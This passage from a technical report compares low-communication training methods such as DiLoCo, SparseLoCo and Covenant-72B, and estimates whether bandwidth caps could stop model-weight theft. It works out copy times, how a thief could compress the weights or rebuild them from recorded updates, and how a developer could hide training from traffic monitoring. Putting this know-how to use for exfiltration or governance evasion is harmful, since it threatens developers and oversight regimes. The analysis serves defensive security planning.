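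Each participant's update was about 2 gigabytes, compared with 144 gigabytes for a 16-bit copy of the model. Each round had 20 minutes of computing followed by an exchange of updates that took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The exchange was shorter than in INTELLECT-1, even though the model was seven times larger.

With the same settings, each site in the trillion-weight example would send an update of about 27 gigabytes every five minutes. That averages 0.73 gigabits per second, or just under 8 terabytes a day.

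This saving shrinks when there are many sites. In an ordinary ring all-reduce, the sites add their gradients together as they pass them on, so the messages don't grow. SparseLoCo's sites each choose different weights to send, so in the simplest version every site needs a separate message from every other site. If K sites pass these messages around a ring, each one sends K − 1 compressed updates, and the advantage over ordinary training falls by a factor of K/2. With two sites the saving stays the same, but with 20 it would be 220-fold instead of 2,200-fold. The Covenant participants avoided the extra sending by uploading each update once to cloud storage, but they still had to download everyone else's.

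Developers can also combine SparseLoCo with fragments. Sarfi and colleagues split a billion-weight model into three fragments, which cut the largest burst from 35 megabytes to 12 without changing the total traffic.

### The methods compared

The next table compares each method with ordinary training between two sites that exchange 16-bit gradients at every step. "Size of each burst" means the amount of data in one exchange. The factors for INTELLECT-1, Decoupled DiLoCo and SparseLoCo are calculated from their published settings.

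| Method | Steps between exchanges (H) | Total traffic | Size of each burst | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, as first published | 500 | 500 times less | Unchanged | 400 million weights |
| DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers (INTELLECT-1) | 100 | 200 times less | 2 times smaller | 10 billion weights |
| Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers | 100 | 400 times less | 32 times smaller with eight fragments | 4 billion weights |
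| Decoupled DiLoCo | 24 | 24 times less, or 96 with 4-bit numbers | About 24 times smaller for a typical piece, or 96 with 4-bit numbers | 12 billion weights |
| SparseLoCo (Covenant-72B) | 30 | About 2,200 times less | 73 times smaller | 72 billion weights |

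## Do low-communication methods hold up in model quality and at frontier scale?

Low-communication training reduces model quality only slightly when a few sites train models of up to about 10 billion weights. With two sites, it has produced slightly better models than ordinary training. Quality falls further as developers add sites, lengthen the interval between exchanges or compress the updates more heavily. The controlled comparisons have only covered models far smaller than frontier models.

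### How much does each extra site cost?

The most systematic evidence comes from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with ordinary training and with DiLoCo. The DiLoCo runs used one, two, four or eight replicas (copies of the model that train separately) and exchanged updates every 30 steps. The researchers searched for the best settings for each size and method so that poor tuning would not distort the comparison. They then used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion weights.

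The table gives the models' loss on text they had not seen in training (lower is better). The last three columns show how DiLoCo's loss differed from that of ordinary training.

| Weights | Loss with ordinary training | Two replicas | Four replicas | Eight replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
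| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

These percentages look tiny, but loss falls very slowly as a developer adds computing. In the ordinary runs it was roughly proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of weights. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the computing required grew with the square of N. To cancel out a higher loss, a developer would therefore have to multiply its computing by about

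(DiLoCo's loss / ordinary loss)^21

because 2 divided by 0.0953 is about 21. A loss 0.3% higher costs about 6% more computing, and one 1.1% higher costs about 26% more. This is only a rough guide, since the formula comes from small models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the same study: going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the computing.

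Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. Their results show this for two replicas, but with four, the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training stopped shrinking at 2.4 billion weights. Curves fitted to the smaller models predicted that DiLoCo with four replicas would overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion weights, yet it was still 0.3% behind at 10 billion. The two largest models used predicted settings, which may explain part of the shortfall. Even so, these results are not enough to assume that the gap disappears at a trillion weights.

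DiLoCo with a single replica beat ordinary training at every size, by 0.4% at 2.4 billion weights. This version saves no traffic, because all the chips still combine their gradients at every step. Its advantage comes from the extra momentum in the outer step. At 10 billion weights, DiLoCo had the same loss with one replica as with two. A developer with fast links could therefore get the same improvement without reducing its traffic.

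The team also varied H from 1 to 300. Exchanging at every step (H = 1) gave the worst results. From H = 5 upward, loss rose as the interval grew, but it rose less for larger models. Training on 4 or 16 times as many tokens didn't change the overall pattern. This matters because developers often train well past 20 tokens per weight to get a better model of a given size.

### Google's tests with independent learners

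Charles and colleagues mostly measured loss. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also reports benchmark scores, for versions of the Gemma 4 design trained on text and images. The table compares its results for ordinary training with those for eight learners that exchange each piece of the model every 24 steps. The scores are averages over seven text benchmarks and seven image benchmarks.

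| Model | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, ordinary | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

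The text scores are nearly equal. Decoupled DiLoCo did slightly worse on images in each of the first three rows, and the 5-billion-weight model scored lower on all seven image benchmarks. The gap disappeared when Google trained a model of that size on a trillion tokens. That run is the best evidence in the table, because its 200 tokens per weight is closer to how developers train models they intend to release.

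The mixture-of-experts result is reassuring because these models have an extra way to fail. Training has to spread the text fairly evenly among the experts, but each learner can balance only the text it processes. Google found no clear harm from this, either in the model shown or in a larger one with 3.8 billion active weights.

Adding more learners also makes the shared model move too little. Google found that the outer gradients of different learners are almost perpendicular, so they partly cancel when averaged. The average of 16 perpendicular gradients of equal length is only a quarter as long as each one. Google therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, then combines them. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-weight model, this raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6. The image score was still 4 points lower than with eight learners.

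### Does the damage appear later?

After initial training, developers train a model further on conversations and tasks to make it a useful assistant. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, found that a model trained with DiLoCo could do much worse after this further training. They trained a model with about 550 million weights using nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. Eight workers exchanged updates every 100 steps during initial training and every 30 steps after that.

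After the final stage, the ordinary model scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The DiLoCo model scored 25%, the same as random guessing. When the team used DiLoCo only for the first stage and ordinary training for the rest, the model still scored 25%. Acker and colleagues suggest that the workers' internal representations had drifted apart in a way later training could not repair.

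This result is a warning, but it may reflect the one small model tested more than the method. DiLoCo's loss was already 0.15 to 0.20 higher in the first stage. Charles and colleagues measured a difference of only 0.045 for a model of the same size with eight replicas, although they used a shorter interval and different data. A model this small barely beats guessing on MMLU even with ordinary training, so a moderate deficit could reduce its score to chance.

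Google got a different result when it gave the same further training to its 5-billion-weight models from the trillion-token runs. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored higher than the ordinary one on a test of school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a harder version of MMLU (18.6 against 21.4). Such large differences in opposite directions look more like noise than a consistent effect. Google concluded that low-communication training has to match ordinary training in the first stage, because later stages do not close a gap left by the first.

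### How far can developers compress the updates?

Google tested compression on a 2-billion-weight model while simulating hardware failures. Compared with 16-bit outer gradients, 4-bit ones raised the loss by 0.09%, 2-bit ones by 32% and 1-bit ones by 83%. The average text score barely changed at 4 bits, but at 2 bits it fell from 55.4 to 42.6. The image score fell from 36.6 to 34.4 at 4 bits, mostly because of one benchmark, and to 5.3 at 2 bits.

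SparseLoCo can go down to 2 bits because of the buffer in which each site keeps what it has not yet sent, a technique called error feedback. Suppose a weight needs to change by 0.3 in every round, but a site can send only 0 or 1. Without a memory, it rounds 0.3 to 0 every time, and after ten rounds the weight has not moved. With a memory, the unsent amount reaches 0.6 in the second round, so the site sends 1 and records that it has sent 0.4 too much. After ten rounds it has sent three 1s, exactly the total required. (SparseLoCo's memory fades slightly each round, which this example ignores.)

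Sarfi and colleagues also tested error feedback without dropping the smaller values, and found that rounding every value to 2 bits did no measurable harm. In the full method, on a model with 512 million weights, the loss was 2.70 with 2-bit, 3-bit or 32-bit values. It rose to 4.79 with 1-bit values, so error feedback allows coarser rounding, but only up to a limit.

The experiments also support the idea that the buffer serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's shared momentum. Removing the momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. When each site kept its own momentum and erased the largest quarter of its values after every exchange, much as SparseLoCo removes what it has sent, the loss was 2.761.

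But the savings from longer intervals and smaller messages do not simply multiply. With eight replicas and an exchange every 15 steps, sending 3% of the values gave a loss of 2.70, against 2.69 for ordinary training. With an exchange every 50 steps, the same share gave 2.83. SparseLoCo had to send at least 12.5% of the values to reach its best loss at that interval, 2.78. An update that covers more steps contains more information, so a site can drop less of it before the loss rises.

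More replicas made this worse. At 50 steps, the best loss was 2.80 with 16 replicas and 2.88 with 32. SparseLoCo still beat DiLoCo in both cases, but by the formula above, ordinary training could reach a loss of 2.88 with about a quarter of the computing. The gap with ordinary training again seems smaller for larger models. With 2 billion weights, 16 replicas and 50 steps, SparseLoCo's loss was 2.36, against 2.34 for ordinary training.

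### What Covenant-72B adds

Covenant-72B shows that a much larger model can train successfully with heavy compression. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each update. Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two similarly sized models that other teams had trained in ordinary data centers.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
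| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven benchmarks and LLaMA-2-70B on two. That is a good result for a model trained on less text over ordinary internet connections. The comparison does not show how much the low-communication method reduced quality, because the three models used different data and training recipes. Covenant-72B also had a final training phase on higher-quality text, which improved its scores on the more complex tests. Measuring the reduction would require training the same model on the same data in one data center, which Sarfi and colleagues say would be too expensive to be practical.

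Progress in the run also began to level off after about 110,000 steps, and the team found that reducing the size of the outer step helped. A developer might have to make similar adjustments in the middle of a much more expensive run.

### Rahman's estimate for larger runs

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate how these losses would add up at larger scales. Rahman wanted to know whether a developer could evade limits on AI training by spreading the work over many small, unregistered groups of chips with slow internet connections. The simulator estimates what fraction of the computing remains useful compared with training in one place:

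efficiency = interval factor × compression factor × replica factor

Each factor is at most 1. (A fourth applies when several sites hold parts of the same copy.) The interval factor is

1 − α × log₁₀(H)

where α shrinks as the model grows. For 250 billion weights, Rahman puts α at about 0.05, so an exchange every 50 steps leaves about 91% of the computing useful. The compression factor is 0.99 even when updates are 150 times smaller. The replica factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the main source of loss in most of Rahman's scenarios.

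With two groups of chips and a 91-billion-weight model, the simulator gives an overall efficiency of 80%. Efficiency falls to 60% with seven groups and 160 billion weights, and to 37% with 34 groups. With 625 groups and 250 billion weights, only 15% of the computing remains useful.

These figures are mostly extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more replicas. The compression factor of 0.99 is a plausible guess, because it comes from Covenant-72B, which had no uncompressed run for comparison.

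The simulator seems to overestimate the losses for a frontier developer with two large sites. It predicts that a fifth of the computing would be wasted, but Charles and colleagues measured no loss with two replicas for models of 2.4, 4 and 10 billion weights. Rahman says the extrapolations generally err toward predicting poor performance. The steep losses come from using dozens or hundreds of replicas, which a developer with a few very large sites can avoid.

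### The distance to the frontier

In May 2026, Rahman described Covenant-72B as the largest published run of this kind. A model with 2 trillion weights would be 28 times the size of Covenant-72B and 200 times the size of the biggest model that Charles and colleagues tested against ordinary training. Covenant-72B used about 1/140 of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. It is also not a mixture of experts, so the direct evidence for that design comes from much smaller models.

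This gap exists partly because volunteers and small companies, which can't afford frontier amounts of computing, have carried out the largest low-communication runs. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training, and would still need more than five years to catch up. It judged that much larger runs were technically feasible but expected frontier companies to avoid training over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centers. They might still use the same methods between a few large sites of their own.

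Public accounts from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft still describe ordinary synchronous training for frontier models, and Google's paper on Decoupled DiLoCo names no production model trained with that method. But Google's team expects that training will need to continue through failures as runs spread over more distant sites.

### Why would a developer with fast links accept any loss?

If training across four sites really does raise the loss by 0.3%, a developer has little reason, on cost alone, to choose slower links. In Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design, the data centers and computers cost about $240 billion. A loss 0.3% higher is roughly equivalent to wasting 6% of that, or about $14 billion. The fast network would cost about $4 billion, including the optical equipment.

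Reliability is a better reason to change methods. Google simulated a run on 150,000 chips in which each chip failed about once a year. Ordinary training used 88% of the available chip time productively, even though it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Decoupled DiLoCo used 94% with two learners and 98% with eight, because a failure interrupted only one learner. With 1.2 million chips, the figures fell to 58%, 70% and 88%, respectively.

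Google's assumed failure rate is high. Rahman cites figures showing that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one per chip every six years. At Meta's rate, a run would need nearly 900,000 chips to have as many interruptions as Google's simulation of 150,000. The benefit is therefore modest for a cluster of 100,000 chips but could be large for the million-chip clusters that Google Cloud now offers. Going from 88% to 98% yields 11% more useful computing, which would more than offset a 6% loss in quality.

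DiLoCo may also shorten training on fast networks. Charles and colleagues found that it works well with larger batches than ordinary training does, so a developer can use more chips at once and take fewer steps. They calculated shorter training times even at 400 gigabits per second, though under idealized assumptions about the hardware.

None of these advantages requires a slow link. A developer that adopts Decoupled DiLoCo for reliability could keep its fast connections for recovering failed learners, moving data and serving customers. If it capped the link, the model would be no worse as long as updates arrived on time. But the developer could no longer easily return to ordinary training across its sites if its next model trained badly with DiLoCo. That risk is hard to estimate because the largest model in a controlled comparison has only 10 billion weights.

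## Would the reduced traffic fit under a cap that stops theft?

With the methods demonstrated so far, a cap on the synchronization link could delay a theft by hours, but not weeks. At Covenant-72B's settings, a link capped at its average rate could still carry a full copy of the weights in about six hours, and a thief who shrinks the weights first would need much less time. Six hours is far better than ten seconds and might be enough if an alarm goes off when the copying starts, but it is not enough if nobody has noticed the intruder.

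### Copy time with fewer and smaller exchanges

When sites synchronize at every step, the copy time is one step. Low-communication training makes each update c times smaller than a 16-bit copy of the weights and sends it only once every H steps. For two sites with steps of T seconds,

copy time = 2P / (2P / (T × H × c)) = T × H × c

The number of weights, P, still cancels out, so a larger model is no harder to steal. But the developer can now lengthen the copy time by raising H or c.

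The table applies the formula to ten-second steps. The copy times are calculated from published settings, not measured. For SparseLoCo and Covenant-72B, c includes the bits that encode each value's position.

| Steps between exchanges (H) | Compression factor (c) | Copy time | Largest published model with these settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 seconds | Frontier models |
| 24 | 4 | 16 minutes | 2 billion weights (Decoupled DiLoCo) |
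| 100 | 2 | 33 minutes | 10 billion (INTELLECT-1) |
| 100 | 4 | 1.1 hours | 4 billion (Streaming DiLoCo) |
| 500 | 1 | 1.4 hours | 400 million (DiLoCo) |
| 50 | 18 | 2.5 hours | 2 billion (SparseLoCo) |
| 30 | 73 | 6.1 hours | 72 billion (Covenant-72B) |
| 100 | 150 | 1.7 days | None |
| 500 | 150 | 8.7 days | None |

The factor of 150 in the last two rows is the default in Rahman's simulator, which takes it from Covenant-72B. But Covenant's factor is 73 when measured against the 16-bit copy that a thief would take, so the last two rows are based on updates about half the size of Covenant's. With c at 73, the times in those rows would be 20 hours and 4.2 days.

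Better encoding could recover some of that difference. Lidin and colleagues calculate that each value's position needs only about 7.4 bits in theory, but they kept 12-bit positions because an encoding close to the theoretical limit added significant overhead. Reaching 7.4 bits would raise c to about 109 and the copy time in the Covenant row to 9 hours.

The formula also assumes that the traffic is even and that the cap equals the average rate. Covenant-72B's training steps took about 40 seconds, so copying its 72 billion weights at the average rate would take about 26 hours. But the participants sent their updates in bursts, over connections that could upload 110 megabits per second, and at that speed a copy would take only about three hours. To get the longer time, a developer has to spread the updates out, as Streaming DiLoCo does.

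Shorter steps reduce the copy time proportionally, and adding sites reduces it too. The five-second steps in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design would halve every figure in the table. If four sites passed SparseLoCo's messages around a ring, each would send three updates per exchange instead of one, and the copy time would fall from 6.1 hours to about two.

### Can a developer just raise H and c?

A copy time of weeks is harder to reach than the formula makes it look. Doubling the interval or the compression ratio doubles the copy time only if the other stays fixed, and in practice a longer interval leaves less room for compression.

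When Sarfi and colleagues lengthened the interval from 15 steps to 50 on a model with 512 million weights, SparseLoCo had to send 12.5% of the values instead of 3%. If each step takes ten seconds, copying the weights would take 1.5 hours at the shorter interval and 1.3 hours at the longer one. With a more compact encoding of the positions, it would take about 2.5 and 2.8 hours. Either way, more than tripling the interval barely helps the defender.

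This makes the 8.7-day row doubtful, because it combines a 500-step interval with heavier compression than Covenant used at 30 steps. Larger models seem to tolerate long intervals better, so the trade-off may be milder at a trillion weights. In the SparseLoCo test with 2 billion weights and a 50-step interval, the training run sent 6.25% of the values, half the share that the smaller model needed. Nobody has published such a test at frontier scale.

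Mixture-of-experts models have had even less testing. Sarfi and colleagues trained one with 645 million weights and got a loss of 2.741 when sending 3% of the values, compared with 2.739 for ordinary training.

The interval between exchanges can also vary during the run. *AutoLoCo* (2026) describes a method that does this and needed 73 exchanges where DiLoCo made 100. Its loss was slightly lower than DiLoCo's (2.784 against 2.802), while ordinary training reached 2.723. Making fewer exchanges cuts total traffic by 27% and raises the average copy time by 37%. The gain would be smaller under a fixed cap, which has to leave room for the period when exchanges are closest together.

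For a theft of the trillion-weight model to take at least 30 days, the cap would have to be about 6 megabits per second. Training with Covenant's settings would need 730 megabits per second. To stay under the cap with Covenant's compression, the sites could exchange updates only once every 3,550 steps, or about 240 times in a 100-day run. The original DiLoCo experiments used intervals of up to 2,000 steps, without compression.

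### When the thief compresses the weights too

So far, the thief has been copying the weights at 16 bits each. A thief who can accept a slightly worse model has less to send. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that attackers could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality. If k is the thief's compression factor, then

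copy time = T × H × c / k

| Settings | Full 16-bit copy | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1, c = 1 | 10 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| H = 100, c = 4 | 1.1 hours | 4 minutes | 40 seconds |
| H = 30, c = 73 (Covenant-72B) | 6.1 hours | 23 minutes | 4 minutes |
| H = 100, c = 150 | 1.7 days | 2.6 hours | 25 minutes |
| H = 500, c = 150 | 8.7 days | 13 hours | 2.1 hours |

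If the thief can compress the weights as much as the developer compresses the updates, the two compression factors cancel, and copying the weights takes as long as the interval between exchanges. For the Covenant settings with ten-second steps, that interval is five minutes.

The 30-day target then looks unattainable. To meet it against a thief who compresses the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the developer would have to leave about 57,000 steps between exchanges. A 100-day run would have 15 exchanges, and each site would train alone for almost a week at a time.

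### What does a tighter cap cost?

Rahman starts from a slow connection and estimates what a developer could train over it, which provides a check on these numbers. In one scenario, a developer trains a model with 250 billion weights over links of 100 megabits per second. Such a link can carry about 1.1 terabytes a day, or roughly two 16-bit copies of the model. One copy takes 11 hours, in the same range as the Covenant row. A connection thousands of times slower than those inside a data center could therefore still carry the weights out overnight.

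Rahman also estimates, for different connection speeds, the cheapest hardware that could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, about half the computing that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Each group of chips in the simulation is equivalent to at most 16 NVIDIA H100s. The copy times in the table follow from the speeds and model sizes.

| Speed of each connection | Weights in the model | Groups of chips | Hardware cost | Time to send a full 16-bit copy |
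|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 91 billion | 16 | $13 million | 24 minutes |
| 300 megabits | 91 billion | 23 | $19 million | 1.3 hours |
| 100 megabits | 160 billion | 34 | $31 million | 7 hours |
| 30 megabits | 250 billion | 168 | $119 million | 1.5 days |
| 10 megabits | 310 billion | 3,082 | $2.8 billion | 5.7 days |

Lowering the cap from 100 to 10 megabits per second multiplies the cost by about 90, and the weights could still be copied in under a week. A developer with two large sites would not have the same cost, because much of it comes from coordinating thousands of small groups. The models also differ between rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the cap. It does suggest that the cost of slower links rises steeply just as the copy time starts to become long enough to help prevent theft.

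These savings also weaken bandwidth limits meant to prevent training. Rahman calculates that a developer evading an AI treaty could complete a run of more than 10²⁵ operations with under 40 megabits per second at each location, which is below the average upload speed of a US internet connection. Rahman therefore considers bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring likely to fail against a determined developer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that exchanges are already far apart, and that a developer could delay them by several steps to hide the pattern. Better compression helps a cap that protects weights, since that cap has to let training traffic through while keeping the model in, but it makes training harder to block because the cap has to be lower than the traffic.

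### How long does a theft have to take?

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) gives no number for the cap. It asks organizations to set the cap so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales". How long is acceptable depends mostly on whether anything alerts the defender once the copying begins.

If an alarm goes off, the cap only has to make copying the weights take longer than the response. No team can investigate and disconnect a link in ten seconds. Six hours would probably be enough for engineers on call, and 23 minutes might be enough if they have permission to stop the run before investigating. An even, capped stream also makes an alarm more likely, because a thief has to take capacity from the training updates. A thief taking a tenth of the link at Covenant's settings would need two and a half days for a full copy, or just under four hours for one compressed to a sixteenth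 of the size.

Without an alarm, a cap stops theft only if copying the weights takes longer than the intruder can stay hidden, which is often weeks. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, reports that the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11. For espionage, it can be as long as four months, according to *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), Positive Technologies' summary of Mandiant's findings.

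The espionage figure is more relevant to model weights. Mandiant describes criminal groups as working for immediate impact, while spies and insiders try to stay in a network as long as possible. A ransomware gang eventually reveals itself by demanding money, which shortens the median. Even so, *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that nearly half of ransomware victims lose data before they detect the intrusion.

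Network equipment is a particular weakness. Mandiant (2026) found that the intruders who stayed longest often hid in devices at the edge of a network, which typically lack standard monitoring. The equipment at either end of a synchronization link is also at the network's edge. A frontier developer probably watches its equipment more closely than the average victim, but it also attracts more capable attackers. These statistics also exclude intrusions that nobody found.

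The time before discovery includes the intruder's preparation, such as finding the weights and gaining access to them. Defenders used to be able to count on this being slow. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker's AI agent, already inside an Argentine healthcare organization's network, switched tactics within 29 seconds when the defenses blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls access to the network. A frontier developer's systems should be harder to get through, but the defender can no longer assume that preparation will use up most of the two weeks.

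Brown and colleagues model the race between theft and discovery by giving the defender a fixed chance of noticing the thief each day. If that chance is p and the copy takes D days, the thief succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ᴰ

A median of 14 days corresponds to a daily chance of detection of about 4.8%. The next table uses this value and a more pessimistic one that gives the defender an even chance of finding the intruder within four months. The table counts only the time spent copying.

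| Time to copy the weights | Chance of finishing unnoticed, 14-day median | Chance of finishing unnoticed, four-month median |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 hours | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1.7 days | 92% | 99% |
| 8.7 days | 65% | 95% |
| 30 days | 23% | 84% |
| 93 days | 1% | 58% |

None of the demonstrated methods gives even a 10% chance of catching an ordinary intruder before a full copy is out. To stop 90% of thefts, a full copy would have to take about 47 days with the 14-day median detection time, and more than a year with the four-month median. Assuming a fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification, since someone filling a fast link should be easier to notice than someone who only watches, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

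A long copy time also limits the thief to an older version of the weights. If the developer closes the link when training ends, a thief who needs 8.7 days to copy the weights can get only a version from at least 8.7 days before the end. In a 100-day run this is a small benefit, because most of the training is done by then. Continued training doesn't prevent the copying, because the thief can save a snapshot inside the site and send it in pieces.

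### Starting and restoring a site

Compressing the updates doesn't shrink the transfer that a new or restored site needs. Such a site needs the current weights and the optimizer's records, which together are about three times the size of the weights alone, or 6 terabytes in the trillion-weight example if every number has 16 bits.

Under a cap, this transfer takes three times as long as copying the weights, even if the link carries nothing else. At Covenant's settings, that is 18 hours. Under the cap that makes copying the weights take 30 days, the transfer would take 90 days, which is most of the length of the run.

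In Google's system, a returning learner waits for the coordinator to send the next piece of the model, which carries a time stamp. It requests a copy of the weights and optimizer records as of that time from a healthy learner. While the copy is being sent, the returning learner stores any new pieces that arrive. Once it has the full copy, it applies the stored pieces in order and rejoins the training.

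Google limits the recovery to 24 steps so that the learner is never too far behind the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* shows that adding a learner causes no downtime as long as the link can send one copy of the model in six steps or less, which is one minute if each step takes ten seconds. A cap that protects against theft by making the model take longer to copy would therefore also slow recovery.

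A developer can avoid many of these transfers. The sites can generate identical starting weights from a shared random seed, so they don't need to send any weights to start a new run. If each site keeps its own checkpoints, both can return to the same saved step after a failure and repeat the lost work. A site that hosts several learners could restore one from another without using the link. But a site that loses everything, or joins in the middle of a run, has to get the model from elsewhere.

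Raising the cap temporarily for such cases would let an intruder open the link by causing a failure. The SL5 draft would instead use encrypted drives to transport anything too large for the cap. The site could store updates from the capped link during the journey and apply them when the drives arrived, much as Google's learners do. However, after a one-day trip, the optimizer's records would be 8,640 steps old. Google limits this to 24 steps to keep recoveries from making training unstable.

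### What someone reading the link can rebuild

A cap does not stop someone who only reads the link, and anyone with the starting weights and all the updates can reconstruct the model. In SparseLoCo, each site multiplies the average of all the sites' updates by a step size and subtracts the result from the shared weights. Covenant-72B used a step size of 1 for most of the run and 0.65 near the end, and its participants kept their copies identical by each doing this subtraction. Covenant was an open project, so it had no reason to hide the updates, but a thief who recorded both directions of a private link between two sites would have the same information.

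DiLoCo's momentum makes the calculation slightly longer but doesn't keep the weights secret. In the earlier example with a single weight, someone who knew that it started at 0.500 and saw the two sites' outer gradients could calculate the later values of 0.447 and 0.411, because the momentum's running total starts at zero. Someone who began recording in the middle of the run would also need the running total at that point.

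A thief has several ways to get a starting point. The initial weights are random numbers, but software usually generates them from a short seed, which may be stored in an ordinary configuration file. An old checkpoint would also work, and the developer may guard it less carefully than the current model. If the run continues training a public model, the starting weights are already available to everyone. In each case, a recording of the link's traffic lets the thief turn a starting point of limited value into an up-to-date copy of the model.

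Low-communication training makes this kind of theft more practical because there is much less to record. In the trillion-weight example, ordinary training sends about 35 petabytes a day over the link, counting both directions. Training with Covenant's settings sends about 16 terabytes a day, which fits on a few storage drives. A complete recording of a 100-day run would be 1.6 petabytes instead of 3,500 petabytes.

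With Decoupled DiLoCo, an eavesdropper may not need a starting copy of the weights, because the coordinator sends each learner the new weights themselves, one piece per step. If that traffic crosses between sites, a recording of 24 consecutive steps contains the whole model. At ten seconds per step, the recording takes four minutes.

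## Does reinforcement learning across sites make caps easier to use?

Reinforcement learning makes a cap practical at sites that only generate practice answers, because they send out text, which can fit under a tight limit. Capping the site that updates the model is still much the same problem as before, because it has to keep sending new weights to the other sites.

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the initial training that earlier sections describe. The model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, software scores each attempt, called a rollout, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model tries each task several times and the software compares the attempts.

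Generating rollouts takes over 70% of the time in reinforcement learning, according to *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It also suits different hardware from training, so developers often run the two on separate chips, sometimes in separate data centers. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two flows between them. Rollouts and scores go to the training site, and updated weights go back to the site generating rollouts. The flow of weights is usually much larger.

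The company Prime Intellect tried reinforcement learning across sites over the public internet in 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors' machines generated rollouts for a model with 32 billion weights while one trusted cluster did all the updating. Each new version of the weights was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to reach the machines, at about 590 megabits per second. Each round of training used 4,096 rollouts. If these averaged 10,000 tokens, the longest target length in the main run, and each token took 4 bytes, the text would have come to about 160 megabytes, nearly 400 times less than the weights.

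### A cap in one direction

Suppose one site updates the trillion-weight model every five minutes, and another generates 100 billion tokens a day. Five minutes is realistic, since *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes training software from the company RadixArk, reports a median step time of 263 seconds for a model with 744 billion weights.

At 4 bytes per token, the generating site sends 400 gigabytes a day, and the scores add almost nothing. With a cap at that rate, copying the 2-terabyte model would take five days. If the small-model compression that reduced chat text to a tenth of its size worked equally well on rollouts, the cap could be ten times lower, and copying the model would take 50 days.

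The training site has to send far more. If it sends the full weights every four steps, it sends 2 terabytes every 20 minutes, or 144 terabytes a day. As on a synchronization link, the cap has to allow this traffic, so copying the weights at the capped rate would take only 20 minutes.

The developer can therefore leave the generating site's incoming connection fast and cap only the outgoing one. This could protect most of the hardware, since INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much computing to generate rollouts as to train. However, ordinary internet protocols confirm receipt of data, which adds outgoing traffic. If the receiver acknowledges every second packet, this traffic is roughly 1 to 2% of the incoming data. Here that is about 2 terabytes a day, five times the size of the rollouts, so the developer would need smaller weight updates or a protocol that sends fewer acknowledgments.

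The five days also depend on the size of the site. Cankaya and colleagues' figures for a serving cluster at full speed imply more than 100 million tokens per chip per day, so fewer than a thousand chips could produce the text in this example. A site that generated ten times as much text would need a cap ten times higher. Splitting the work among ten sites with separate caps would avoid raising the cap at any one site, but each site would hold its own full copy of the weights.

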